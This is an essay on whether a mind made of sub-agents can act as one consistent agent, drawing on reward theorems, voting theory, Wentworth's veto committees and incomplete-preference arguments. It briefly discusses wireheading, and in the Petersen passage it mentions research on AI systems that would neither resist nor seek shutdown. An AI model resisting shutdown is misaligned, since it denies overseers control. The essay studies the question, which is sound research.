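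To see what this axiom requires, take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t before each of them. The extra step must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step but not on the futures:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A means step t followed by A. Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens and which has a utility of 0. If r(t) is the utility of step t alone, then for any history h

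u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues' Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a utility function of this form represents them. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the sum r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. When γ is the same for every step, this sum is the ordinary discounted return.

Under temporal γ-indifference, an earlier step can make later differences matter less but cannot reverse them, which rules out a simple kind of turn-taking. Suppose a mind acts once in the morning and once in the evening, and its goal is to eat once and drink once, in either order. It should prefer drinking in the evening if it ate in the morning, and eating if it drank. If the evening looks the same in both cases, the first preference requires an evening drink to earn more reward than an evening meal, and the second requires the opposite, so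 no Markov reward can satisfy both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks have no Markov reward, and provides efficient algorithms that check whether a task has one and construct it if it does.

The problem disappears if the evening observation includes what happened in the morning. The body already provides this kind of memory for hunger and thirst. A full stomach feels different from an empty one, so eating when full and eating when hungry are different steps and can receive different rewards. But the stomach doesn't record which part of the mind got its choice last time. A mind whose parts take turns for fairness would need to store that record and include it in its current observation. Parts with different discount factors can cause further trouble, because a delay then reduces what is at stake for some parts more than for others.

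Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the standard axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This reply defends the theorem but makes it harder to apply to a divided mind, because if choices do not reveal the goal, we need some other reason to think that the whole mind has one.

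### One aim above a floor

Some goals do not combine their parts at all. A person might want to earn as much as possible while keeping their risk of injury below some limit. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show why such a goal can violate independence and continuity. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, and each pair of choices produces two totals. Here the first total stands for food and the second for safety.

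| Choices | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise average food while keeping average safety at 0 or higher. Any gamble that meets this safety requirement is better than any that does not.

A coin toss between RL and RR averages ½ for food and 0 for safety, so it meets the floor. Choosing LL for certain gives more food, but its safety of −1 is below the floor, so the toss is better. If each option is replaced with an even chance of that option or RR, the toss mixture averages ¼ for food and ½ for safety, and the LL mixture averages ½ for food and 0 for safety. Both mixtures meet the floor, and the LL mixture is better because it provides more food. Mixing both options with RR has therefore reversed their ranking, which independence forbids. The added safety makes LL acceptable but doesn't help the toss, which already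 met the floor.

For continuity, keep the coin toss between RL and RR as the best option. The middle option is a toss between LR and RR, which averages 0 for both food and safety. The worst is LR for certain, which falls below the floor. Mixing even a tiny chance of LR into the best option brings average safety below 0, so the mixture is worse than the middle option. With no chance of LR, it is better. It is never exactly as good, so continuity fails. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the worst option in this example, but by their own figures RR meets the floor.)

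A fixed exchange rate between food and safety does not solve the problem. Suppose food has weight 1 − w and safety has weight w, so that LL scores 1 − w and RR scores w. LL scores higher if w is below ½, and RR scores higher if w is above ½. If w is exactly ½, they tie, and so does every gamble between them. The best way to meet the original goal is an even gamble between RR and a history with food, but no value of w makes that gamble better than both of its parts.

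The result depends on applying the floor to an average. A mind could instead make the chance of an unsafe outcome as small as possible, and consider food only to break ties. This would satisfy independence but still violate continuity, because no amount of food could compensate for any extra risk. If the mind replaced this absolute rule with a very large penalty for each unsafe outcome, it would satisfy continuity too. A single reward can therefore describe an animal with an overwhelming fear of starvation, but not one with an absolute rule against risking it. The two animals would be hard to tell apart by experiment, because they might behave differently only when the risks are tiny.

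Whether caution can be written as one reward also depends on its form. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could spend time in either of two compartments with the same average payoff, and it learned to prefer the one with less variation. This caution is consistent with the axioms because it arises only from a reward that penalises large departures from the set point disproportionately more than small ones. Bowling and colleagues consider a goal that penalises variation in the total reward. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. It must remember the first number to do this, so a reward that depends only on the latest step will not work unless the agent's observation includes that number.

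### Does every behaviour maximise some reward?

An observer can always invent a reward that fits an animal's behaviour, as with the rule-following mouse earlier. Restricting the claim to Markov rewards does not prevent this. If the animal's rule depends only on its latest observation, the invented reward depends only on that observation and the action. Keramati and Gutkin describe the same circularity in theories of animal learning that explain behaviour as reward-seeking but define reward as whatever animals seek.

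The Markov reward theorem avoids this circularity because it starts with the animal's full set of preferences, not only what it did. These preferences determine the reward completely except for its unit of measurement. An experimenter can learn more about them by removing the animal's favourite option and seeing what it chooses next. Bowling and colleagues also define goals without mentioning the environment, so the same reward should still work when the surroundings change. For example, a thirsty mouse that always licks the left spout, which gives water, could be maximising a reward for licking left or a reward for reducing thirst. If the experimenter swaps the spouts, the mouse will keep licking left under the first reward but learn to lick right under the second.

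Limiting the reward to a few variables helps only if researchers choose them in advance and keep the same formula across experiments. Keramati and Gutkin come close to this by basing reward on bodily quantities that can be measured independently of the animal's choices. Their theory makes testable predictions. For example, a portion large enough to take the animal past its set point should be less rewarding than a smaller one. If an animal will experience two outcomes, one that moves it closer to its set point and one that moves it further away, it should choose the helpful one first.

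Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of overeating is less secure. They add a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food because animals may keep eating rich food after they have met their energy needs. If researchers set T to whatever value makes the animal overeat, the explanation is circular again. It would be informative if they could estimate T from one experiment and use it to predict choices in another.

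The hungry and thirsty mice that Richman and colleagues studied provide a harder test. Suppose a mouse is 3 units short of both food and water, and each mouthful reduces one shortage by 1 unit. The table shows the mouse's drive after each mouthful if it alternates between food and water, and if it drinks three times before eating three times.

| Mouthful | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
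| Alternating | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Drinking, then eating | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Alternating never leaves a higher drive, and it leaves a lower one after the second, third and fourth mouthfuls, so it gives a higher return for any discount factor above 0 and below 1. This holds for any version of the drive formula with n above 1, because two moderate shortages then produce less drive than one large shortage and one small one. Yet the real mice ate and drank in long runs. This suggests that the reward is wrong for these mice, or that switching carries a penalty the formula omits. The two spouts were equally easy to reach, so the penalty would probably have to arise in the brain. A theory with a switching penalty would fit the runs, but that fit would count as evidence only if the theory also predicted something else, such as how long the runs last under new conditions.

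### One reward, many desires

A mind can learn from a single reward without making that reward its goal. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains this with a learner that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The learner can discover how much reward a plan brings only by experiencing that reward, so it chooses between imagined plans using learned estimates of how desirable various things are, which Byrnes calls desires.

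He compares the learning process to a demon that edits the learner's desires. If the learner gives an outcome 10 points of desire but the reward is −5, the demon tries to reduce the mismatch. It doesn't understand the world or what caused the reward, so it follows rough rules, such as changing the desirability of whatever the learner was thinking about at the time.

In a common learning rule, desirability changes after each experience by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, which is the reward minus the expected reward. Suppose candy gives a child a reward of 10 and the fraction is one half. The desirability of candy rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and 8.75, and eventually approaches 10. By then the child expects the reward, so there is almost no error left. The training came from a signal that candy produces in the child's brain. If the child later learns about this signal, thinking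 about it creates no new error, so the child still wants candy but doesn't come to want the signal.

Researchers call the pursuit of the reward signal itself *wireheading*. Byrnes expects people may acquire some desire for the signal, because they sometimes think about it when an unexpected reward arrives. But people also learn to associate rewards with food and friendship, and almost nobody cares only about the signal.

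The resulting desires need not be consistent. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to start the day early but also wanting to keep one's head on the pillow. The same plan can also seem attractive when the learner thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way. The learner may not have noticed that it is the same plan, and the demon cannot work this out. A consistent reward can therefore train a mind whose preferences violate the axioms.

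Byrnes also suggests how bodily needs could change desires immediately. In his model, several parts of the brain predict a plan's consequences, such as how much food it will bring. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitor the body's condition, use these predictions to score the plan, adding points for food when the person is hungry and subtracting them when the person is too full. So the person doesn't have to learn from scratch that food is less desirable after a large meal.

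A reward can also fail to match the need it is supposed to represent. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. Animals soon learned to peck the yellow key if it delivered water to the mouth, but not if it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses the taste and feel of food and water to estimate how much they will reduce a need, and bases the reward on that estimate. This could also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. The proof that maximising reward keeps the body stable therefore requires these estimates to be right on average.

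If the learner kept returning to every situation, prediction errors might gradually bring its desires into line with its rewards. Byrnes describes the learner and the demon together as a reward-maximising agent. But the learner's desires affect which experiences it has. Someone who became ill after their first oyster may never eat another, so their dislike can persist even if most oysters would be rewarding.

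Byrnes's argument shows less about sub-agents than it might seem to. He says that the brain always chooses the more desirable plan, but admits that this is almost true by definition, because he counts anything that influences the choice as a desire. His substantive claim is that learned scores in the brain determine its choices. Those scores can conflict, but a single planner uses all of them. A desire for candy, for example, can't find a new route to the shop by itself. It would become a sub-agent only if it could direct some of the planning towards its own aim.

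## Can sub-agents that disagree choose as one consistent agent?

When a mind contains several sub-agents with their own aims, it needs a way to combine their rankings into one choice. Under majority voting, for example, the mind's choices can be inconsistent even when each sub-agent is consistent.

### Voting in a circle

Suppose a mouse has a thirst unit, a hunger unit and a tiredness unit, each with its own ranking of three options.

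| | Thirst unit | Hunger unit | Tiredness unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Drink | Eat | Rest |
| Second | Eat | Rest | Drink |
| Third | Rest | Drink | Eat |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The thirst unit ranks eating second because food contains some water. The hunger unit ranks drinking last because water fills the stomach without feeding the mouse. The tiredness unit prefers drinking to eating because drinking takes less effort.

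When the units vote on each pair, thirst and tiredness outvote hunger, so drinking beats eating. Thirst and hunger outvote tiredness, so eating beats resting. Hunger and tiredness outvote thirst, so resting beats drinking. The mouse as a whole has a cyclic preference, although none of its parts has one.

What the mouse does then depends on the order of the votes. If it compares drinking with eating first, and then compares the winner with resting, it rests. If it starts with eating and resting, it ends up drinking. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whatever sets the order of the votes controls what the mouse does. Cycles can also cost money. Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who starts with A, trades it for C and then trades C for B, but prefers A to B and so pays a small sum to get A back. This person is called a *money pump*, because they end up with what they started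 with and less money.

Without ties, three sub-agents can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Cycles are therefore rare if every ranking is equally likely, but sub-agents that specialise in different needs may not rank options at random.

People sometimes choose in a circle too. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, discussed an experiment in which students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each came first on one quality, second on another and last on the third. A student who always picked the partner who was better on two of the three qualities would choose in a circle, and some students did. May argued, partly from this evidence, that utility theory cannot even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations.

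A circle can also arise by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. But coin-tossers' circles would run in both directions equally often, whereas those of people who counted advantages would all run the same way. The direction of the circles is therefore better evidence of counting than their number. Even circles that all ran the same way would not show that each quality had its own sub-agent, because a single chooser who counted advantages would make the same choices.

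### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Other voting rules avoid cycles but have different problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of members, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any rankings the members might have, and always gives the whole a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every member ranks one option above another, so does the whole.
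- The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the whole always adopts.

Arrow was thinking of societies, but his proof applies equally to sub-agents in one mind. A mind that combines its sub-agents' rankings must give up at least one of his conditions.

A mind made of sub-agents could choose consistently if one of them were a dictator, but the others would then matter only when the dictator was indifferent. Majority voting can also give consistent choices if the sub-agents' preferences happen to follow the right pattern. For example, if the options are different amounts of food, and each sub-agent has a favourite amount and likes an option less the further it is from that amount, majority voting never produces a cycle. Drinking, eating and resting have no natural order of this kind.

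Giving up the third condition allows methods such as the Borda count, which here gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Suppose three sub-agents rank drinking first, eating second and resting third, while two others rank eating first, resting second and drinking third. Drinking gets 6 points, eating 7 and resting 2, so the mind eats. If resting, the lowest-scoring option, becomes impossible, drinking beats eating by three votes to two, so the mind switches to drinking even though no sub-agent has changed how it ranks the two.

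Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, uses a method from electrical circuit analysis to explain how majority voting and the Borda count are related. The method treats each margin of victory as a current flowing between two options. In the example with five sub-agents, drinking beats eating by 1, eating beats resting by 5, and resting loses to drinking by 1, so the margins around the circle are 1, 5 and −1. Their average, 5/3, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it from each margin leaves −2/3, 10/3 and −8/3, which put eating slightly ahead of drinking and both well ahead of resting. These differences are proportional to the gaps between the options' Borda scores. In the vote between thirst, hunger and tiredness, every margin is 1, so subtracting the cyclic part leaves zero, and the Borda count gives every option 3 points.

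The Borda count is a crude measure of how much each member wants something, because it counts only places in a ranking. A thirst unit that ranks drinking first has the same influence whether the mouse is badly dehydrated or slightly thirsty. Economists have long doubted whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's wants. The comparison may be easier inside one brain, where units could send stronger or weaker signals, although equally strong signals need not represent equally urgent needs.

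### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, proved a more encouraging theorem about members that can rank gambles as well as outcomes. Suppose every member satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and so does the whole. Suppose also that the whole respects unanimity. If all the members are indifferent between two gambles, the whole is too, and if at least one member prefers the first gamble and none prefers the second, the whole prefers the first. The whole's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights and possibly an added constant:

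U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

With two members, each gamble gives a pair of expected utilities, (u₁, u₂). If two gambles give the same pair, both members are indifferent between them, so the whole must be too. U therefore depends only on the pair. The axioms also require the whole to value a coin toss between two gambles halfway between its values for each, and the same applies to other odds. A function with this property can't bend, so U must have the form w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c. The second half of the unanimity condition makes the weights positive.

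This explains why the person choosing between lunch and status in a meeting maximised one utility function as long as the two precisions stayed fixed. It also shows why other divided minds don't maximise one. In Kulveit's version of the meeting, both units push for their own plan and the person fidgets, although both would prefer the sandwich at the table, which breaks unanimity. A mind breaks independence if it strictly prefers a coin toss between food and water because the toss is fair to both parts.

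The theorem does not determine the weights, because any positive weights would satisfy it. Suppose the thirst unit gives drinking a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and the hunger unit does the same for eating. If the mouse is indifferent between a guaranteed drink and a gamble with a 50% chance of a meal and a 50% chance of rest, then w_thirst = ½w_hunger, so hunger has twice the weight of thirst. But a utility scale has no natural unit. If we write the hunger unit's utility for a meal as 10 instead of 1, the same choices give hunger only a fifth of the weight of thirst. The weights therefore show which need matters more only if we have some other reason to treat one unit of each utility as equal.

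Weights in a real mind could come from the precision of each unit's signal, or from the strength of the connections through which it influences action. Evolution or learning might adjust them until the animal survived well. The sub-agents might also bargain over them, but then the weights would partly reflect which one could hold out longest. If the weights change whenever one sub-agent gains power over the others, no sum with fixed weights describes the mind over time. Harsanyi also assumed the members agree about probabilities.

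More fundamentally, the theorem describes a whole that already satisfies the axioms. It gives no reason why quarrelling sub-agents should form such a whole.

### A committee with vetoes

A mind might avoid money pumps even without a complete ranking of its options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes someone choosing a pizza who prefers either mushroom or pepperoni to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. If offered a swap between mushroom and pepperoni, they keep the one they already have.

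Wentworth describes this person as a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee changes its pizza only if neither member objects. Starting from plain cheese, it will add either topping, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. The pepperoni member will then veto a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the mushroom member will veto the reverse, but neither objects to having both.

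Nobody can turn this committee into a money pump. Every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of trades can return the committee to its original pizza with less money. Yet no utility function describes its choices, because it has no preference between mushroom and pepperoni but does not treat them as tied either. If they were tied, a small discount on one would persuade it to switch, and it does not.

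We could list the options so that preferred ones always come later, and use each option's position as its utility. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. There are two such lists for the pizza, because mushroom can come before or after pepperoni, and each adds a preference that the committee doesn't have.

Wentworth argues that, for any finite set of options, a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. The minimum number of members is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is 2 in the pizza example. An infinite set of options may require infinitely many members.

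Nau proves a related result about gambles in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. Removing completeness from a standard list of axioms gives preferences represented by a set of expected utilities rather than one. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it. If each function were a sub-agent, a mind with a hunger unit and a thirst unit would also contain infinitely many sub-agents with averages of their utilities. It is therefore safer to treat the functions as a description of the mind's choices than as a list of its parts.

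The committee's final pizza depends on its starting point and the order of the offers. If it starts with plain cheese, it accepts whichever of mushroom or pepperoni is offered first and later refuses the other. Wentworth handles more complicated cases by adding hidden states. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states removes the apparent contradiction. The person cannot move directly between these two states, so they never have to rank them.

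Wentworth's main example is financial markets. The division of wealth among traders affects what the market does next, but traders will never agree to simply hand their wealth to one another. The market therefore has no preference between different divisions of wealth. Human behaviour also seems to depend heavily on its history, and Wentworth proposes that in most situations it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers.

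The hungry and thirsty mice are a rough test of the committee model. A committee with a hunger unit and a thirst unit would keep eating once it had started, much as the mice did. But the hunger unit should veto any switch to water until the mouse is full, and the mice did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggested that a mind does not need all its sub-agents to agree, because only some are strong enough to block any given decision, and those together look like a committee with vetoes. A mouse could then switch to water once its hunger unit became too weak to block the change, but this explanation would require a theory of what makes a sub-agent strong.

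### Do incomplete preferences imply sub-agents?

Another reader objected that people who describe the mind as a collection of sub-agents are claiming more than that its preferences are incomplete and free of cycles. If a committee can represent any preferences of that kind, then finding one that fits a mind's preferences is little evidence of what is inside the mind.

Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is a serious constraint. He compared it to an electric field, in which moving an electron from one point to another takes the same energy by any route. Most imaginable fields lack this property, and most imaginable patterns of choice contain cycles. This shows that the committee model could turn out to be false, but not that a mind that fits the model contains a committee.

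Wentworth also conjectured that evolution would favour minds that really consist of sub-agents. He reasoned that if the parts of a mind are consistent maximisers with vetoes, evolution can change the parts without making the mind waste resources going round in circles. A mind built some other way might also avoid cycles, but a small mutation would probably bring them back. Even if he is right, the advantage comes from the veto and not merely from having sub-agents, because the thirst, hunger and tiredness units were consistent too, and majority voting still sent the mouse round in a circle.

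### Agreeing in advance

Wentworth later decided he had been wrong to think vetoes did the committee no harm, and he credits the change to Nate Soares, another researcher on the theory of agents. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells some of the conversations behind the dispute. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

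In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that John will accept the first trade and David the second. Their joint preferences would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

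Whether both benefit depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 20 of 100 evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They get no other offers. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with mushroom on 20 fewer evenings, anchovy on 40 fewer and pepperoni on 60 more. John gains 100 points, but David loses 20.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the agreement. John always gives up his veto, but David gives his up with a probability of one third. On average, 20 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the expected result is 20 fewer mushroom evenings, 20 more pepperoni evenings and the same number of anchovy evenings. John and David each expect to gain 20 points.

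They draw lots only once, when they make the agreement, and the result always leaves one of them with a reason to break it. If David keeps his veto, John gets anchovy instead of mushroom on 20 evenings and loses 20 points. David also loses 20 points overall if he loses his veto. A court can enforce a contract between two people, but with sub-agents, something in the mind would have to hold the loser to the agreement.

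The argument applies whenever the whole prefers B to A but does not rank some third option, C, against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this *strong incompleteness*. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. If there is no such trio, the options fall into groups. The whole does not rank options within a group, but it ranks every member of one group above every member of the next. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. They conclude that a committee either already behaves like a utility maximiser or could gain by making an agreement, so only a utility maximiser is stable unless bargaining breaks down.

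They list several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that the members think ahead when they make the agreement but afterwards consider only the next trade. This could make sense if evolution had designed the members' preferences in advance. For a mind, that would also make enforcement less of a problem, because evolution might have produced sub-agents that never vetoed the useful trades.

Readers raised other problems. Reaching an agreement can take a lot of time and effort, and members with private information can't always agree on a deal that would benefit them all. Some changes also can't be reversed. For example, John and David may care whether each of them is alive, but no trade can revive one who has died, so the opposite trades that would balance the contract may never become available.

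### Planning ahead

Elliott Thornley denies that incomplete preferences must lead to waste. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that the theorems AI researchers cite for this claim do not establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it does not imply that anyone with other preferences will lose out.

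Money-pump arguments do address losses, but they need further assumptions. Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument that Ruth Chang suggested earlier. Suppose a mouse can't rank a drink against either a large meal or a slightly smaller one. It starts with the large meal, swaps it for the drink, then swaps the drink for the smaller meal. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the mouse ends up with a smaller meal.

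Thornley points out that nothing forces the mouse to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the large meal for the drink, it keeps the drink. If the mouse knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. It would not have given up the large meal if everything available afterwards had been worse, so at least one later option must be acceptable. The mouse must remember past offers to follow this policy.

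In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed a broader rule, which he called Caprice. The mind compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. If John and David know that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will make at least the first trade without any contract, because both would be better off with pepperoni than with mushroom. The rule then allows them to stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since they do not rank those two.

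Wentworth objected that people rarely know which trades they will be able to make. When David and John are offered anchovy, they may not know whether they will be offered pepperoni later. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble and compare it with their other options.

Thornley illustrated this with careers scored on love and money. Working as an accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accounting job scores 0 and 11, and working as a musician scores 10 and 0. The chooser is unsure how to balance the two, and accepts any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 for love, with the rest going to money. In the example, leaving accountancy for music gives a 90% chance of remaining a musician and a 10% chance of ending up in the better-paid accounting job, so the expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley wrote 0.11, but this does not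 affect his conclusion.) With a weight of 0.6 on love, the gamble scores 5.84 and staying in accountancy scores 4. With 0.6 on money, the gamble scores 4.26 and staying scores 6. Neither choice is better on both weightings, so staying is not a mistake.

Another participant disagreed, because someone who stays in accountancy might miss the better-paid job, while the other possible outcome is only incomparable. This suggests a rule that one gamble beats another if it never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. Thornley showed that the rule leads to a cycle. In one example, a coin toss gives a slightly smaller drink on heads and a slightly larger meal on tails. An ordinary drink beats the toss, because it is better on heads and incomparable on tails. The toss beats an ordinary meal, because it is incomparable on heads and better on tails. The drink should therefore beat the meal, but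 if food and drink exchange roles, the same reasoning implies that the meal should beat the drink.

A weaker principle avoids this cycle. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains a meal and which contains a drink, and someone adds a small treat to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, their contents are incomparable. But the left box offers the same chances of a meal or a drink as the right box, plus a treat either way. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that a rational chooser must prefer the left box. A committee of expected-utility maximisers would agree, because the treat raises every member's expected utility.

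The same principle supports part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Their randomised agreement replaces some of the chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni, so it improves on a committee that vetoes trades one at a time. But a committee that plans ahead and knows how likely each offer is could choose an equally good plan from the start. The agreement therefore shows that vetoing trades without planning ahead is wasteful, but it doesn't show that every mind with incomplete preferences is wasteful.

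### Does planning complete the preferences?

Sami Petersen formalised this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He and Thornley are interested in AI systems that would neither resist nor seek being shut down, because they would not rank being shut down against staying on. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails because their agent looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative.

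Petersen's own rule is *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent rules out any available plan that is strictly worse than another and picks freely from the rest. If several plans remain acceptable later, it avoids those that were worse than another plan at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences is invulnerable if it follows this rule, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

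A mind might follow this rule and still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank hay against water and arbitrarily sets off towards one of them. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will go, but this doesn't mean it has come to prefer that option, because the other was equally acceptable when it made its plan.

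Offers the agent did not anticipate can restrict it more seriously. If a mouse has turned down a large meal for a drink and a smaller meal then appears, the rule requires it to keep the drink, even though it can't rank the drink against the smaller meal. Petersen proves that this effect is limited if the options fall into classes, such as meals and drinks, and the mouse can rank any two options within a class but none across classes. At least one option in each class then remains open, however many choices the mouse makes. In this example, the mouse can still choose arbitrarily between the best meal and the best drink.

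Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences when it first picks a plan, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference, since an agent that picks a drink over a large meal today might pick the meal tomorrow. If it still sometimes picked the meal after a slight improvement to the drink, it could not have valued the original two equally either.

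Harsanyi's formula helps explain the disagreement. If the mind can choose between plans at random, any plan that it cannot improve for one member without harming another maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. An observer who sees the mind carry out one such plan can therefore describe it as a maximiser, as Wentworth claims. But the observer has to choose the weights after seeing the plan. If the mind picks a different plan the next time it faces the same choice, the observer may need different weights to explain it. A single utility function could explain both choices only if it gave the plans equal utility. If one plan then improved slightly and the mind still sometimes chose the other, that function would no longer fit its choices.

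Thornley admits that nothing in his account gives a mind a reason to keep its preferences incomplete. If the mouse came to prefer drinks over meals, it would choose drinks every time, and its present preferences do not rank that as worse than choosing arbitrarily. A minor change in how its sub-agents interact could complete its preferences in this way, so the mouse would have no reason to resist such a change.

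## What if the sub-agents look ahead over different spans of time?

Sub-agents that all want the same thing can still disagree if some care more than others about the distant future. Each may be consistent on its own, and Harsanyi's weighted sum can combine their preferences at any one moment, but the combined preferences can still change as time passes.

### Ten now or twelve later

Suppose a mind has two sub-agents of equal weight that both want food. The impatient one has a discount factor of 0.5 and the patient one a discount factor of 0.95. The mind can have 10 units of food now or 12 units one step later. The impatient sub-agent values the 12 at 0.5 × 12 = 6, so it prefers the 10. The patient one values it at 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, so it prefers to wait. If both rewards move further away by the same amount, say ten steps, neither sub-agent changes its preference, because each multiplies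 both of its values by the same number.

The average of the two sub-agents' values does not have this property.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of 10 | Value of 12 one step later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.70 | Take 10 |
| 1 | 7.25 | 6.92 | Take 10 |
| 2 | 5.76 | 5.89 | Wait for 12 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.42 | Wait for 12 |

Ten steps ahead, the mind plans to wait for the larger reward, but it switches to the smaller one when that is one step away. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. From a distance, the impatient sub-agent places almost no value on either reward, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001, so the patient one decides. When the food is at hand, the impatient sub-agent loses 4 by waiting and the patient one gains only 1.4.

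The reversal also makes the mind a money pump. It will pay a little to exchange a claim to the 10 for a claim to the 12 while both are far away, then pay again to swap back when the 10 arrives. At each moment the mind's preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility, but its utility function changes over time.

The mind could instead keep to its first plan. That plan discounted food at step ten by a factor of 0.5¹⁰ for the impatient sub-agent and 0.95¹⁰ for the patient one, and the mind must keep those proportions when step ten arrives. The patient sub-agent's relative weight therefore grows by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 at every step, reaching about 613 to 1 after ten steps. With these weights, waiting is worth 11.39 and taking the food is worth 10, so the mind waits as planned. But the sub-agents started with equal weight, and the impatient one now has almost no influence.

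### Why a compromise discount factor fails

If the mind tries to avoid both outcomes by adopting one discount factor between 0.5 and 0.95, it will sometimes overrule both sub-agents at once. Jackson and Yariv prove this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015.

They consider members who share one stream of consumption and discount it at constant but different rates. The whole must respect unanimity and be time consistent. By their definition, a time-consistent whole doesn't change its ranking of two streams when the same first step is added to both, and its ranking doesn't depend on what the streams share at any other step. An earlier theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans implies that such a whole must use a single discount factor if its preferences are also continuous.

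If that factor were higher than 0.95, the whole mind would sometimes postpone food when both sub-agents wanted it sooner. If it were lower than 0.5, the mind would sometimes take food sooner when both wanted to wait. The harder case is a factor in between, such as 0.725. Suppose someone offers the mind 10 more units of food now, 29 fewer one step later and 20 more the step after that.

| | Discount factor | Value of the offer |
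|---|---|---|
| Impatient sub-agent | 0.5 | 10 − 14.5 + 5 = 0.5 |
| Patient sub-agent | 0.95 | 10 − 27.55 + 18.05 = 0.5 |
| Whole mind | 0.725 | 10 − 21.03 + 10.51 = −0.52 |

Both sub-agents would accept the offer, but the whole refuses it. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer for any discount factor between the members' own. The whole must therefore use the discount factor of one member. A similar argument shows that it must also value consumption at each moment as that member does, so if all the members have different discount factors, one of them is a dictator. The proof needs more than two periods, and the problem disappears if all the members discount equally.

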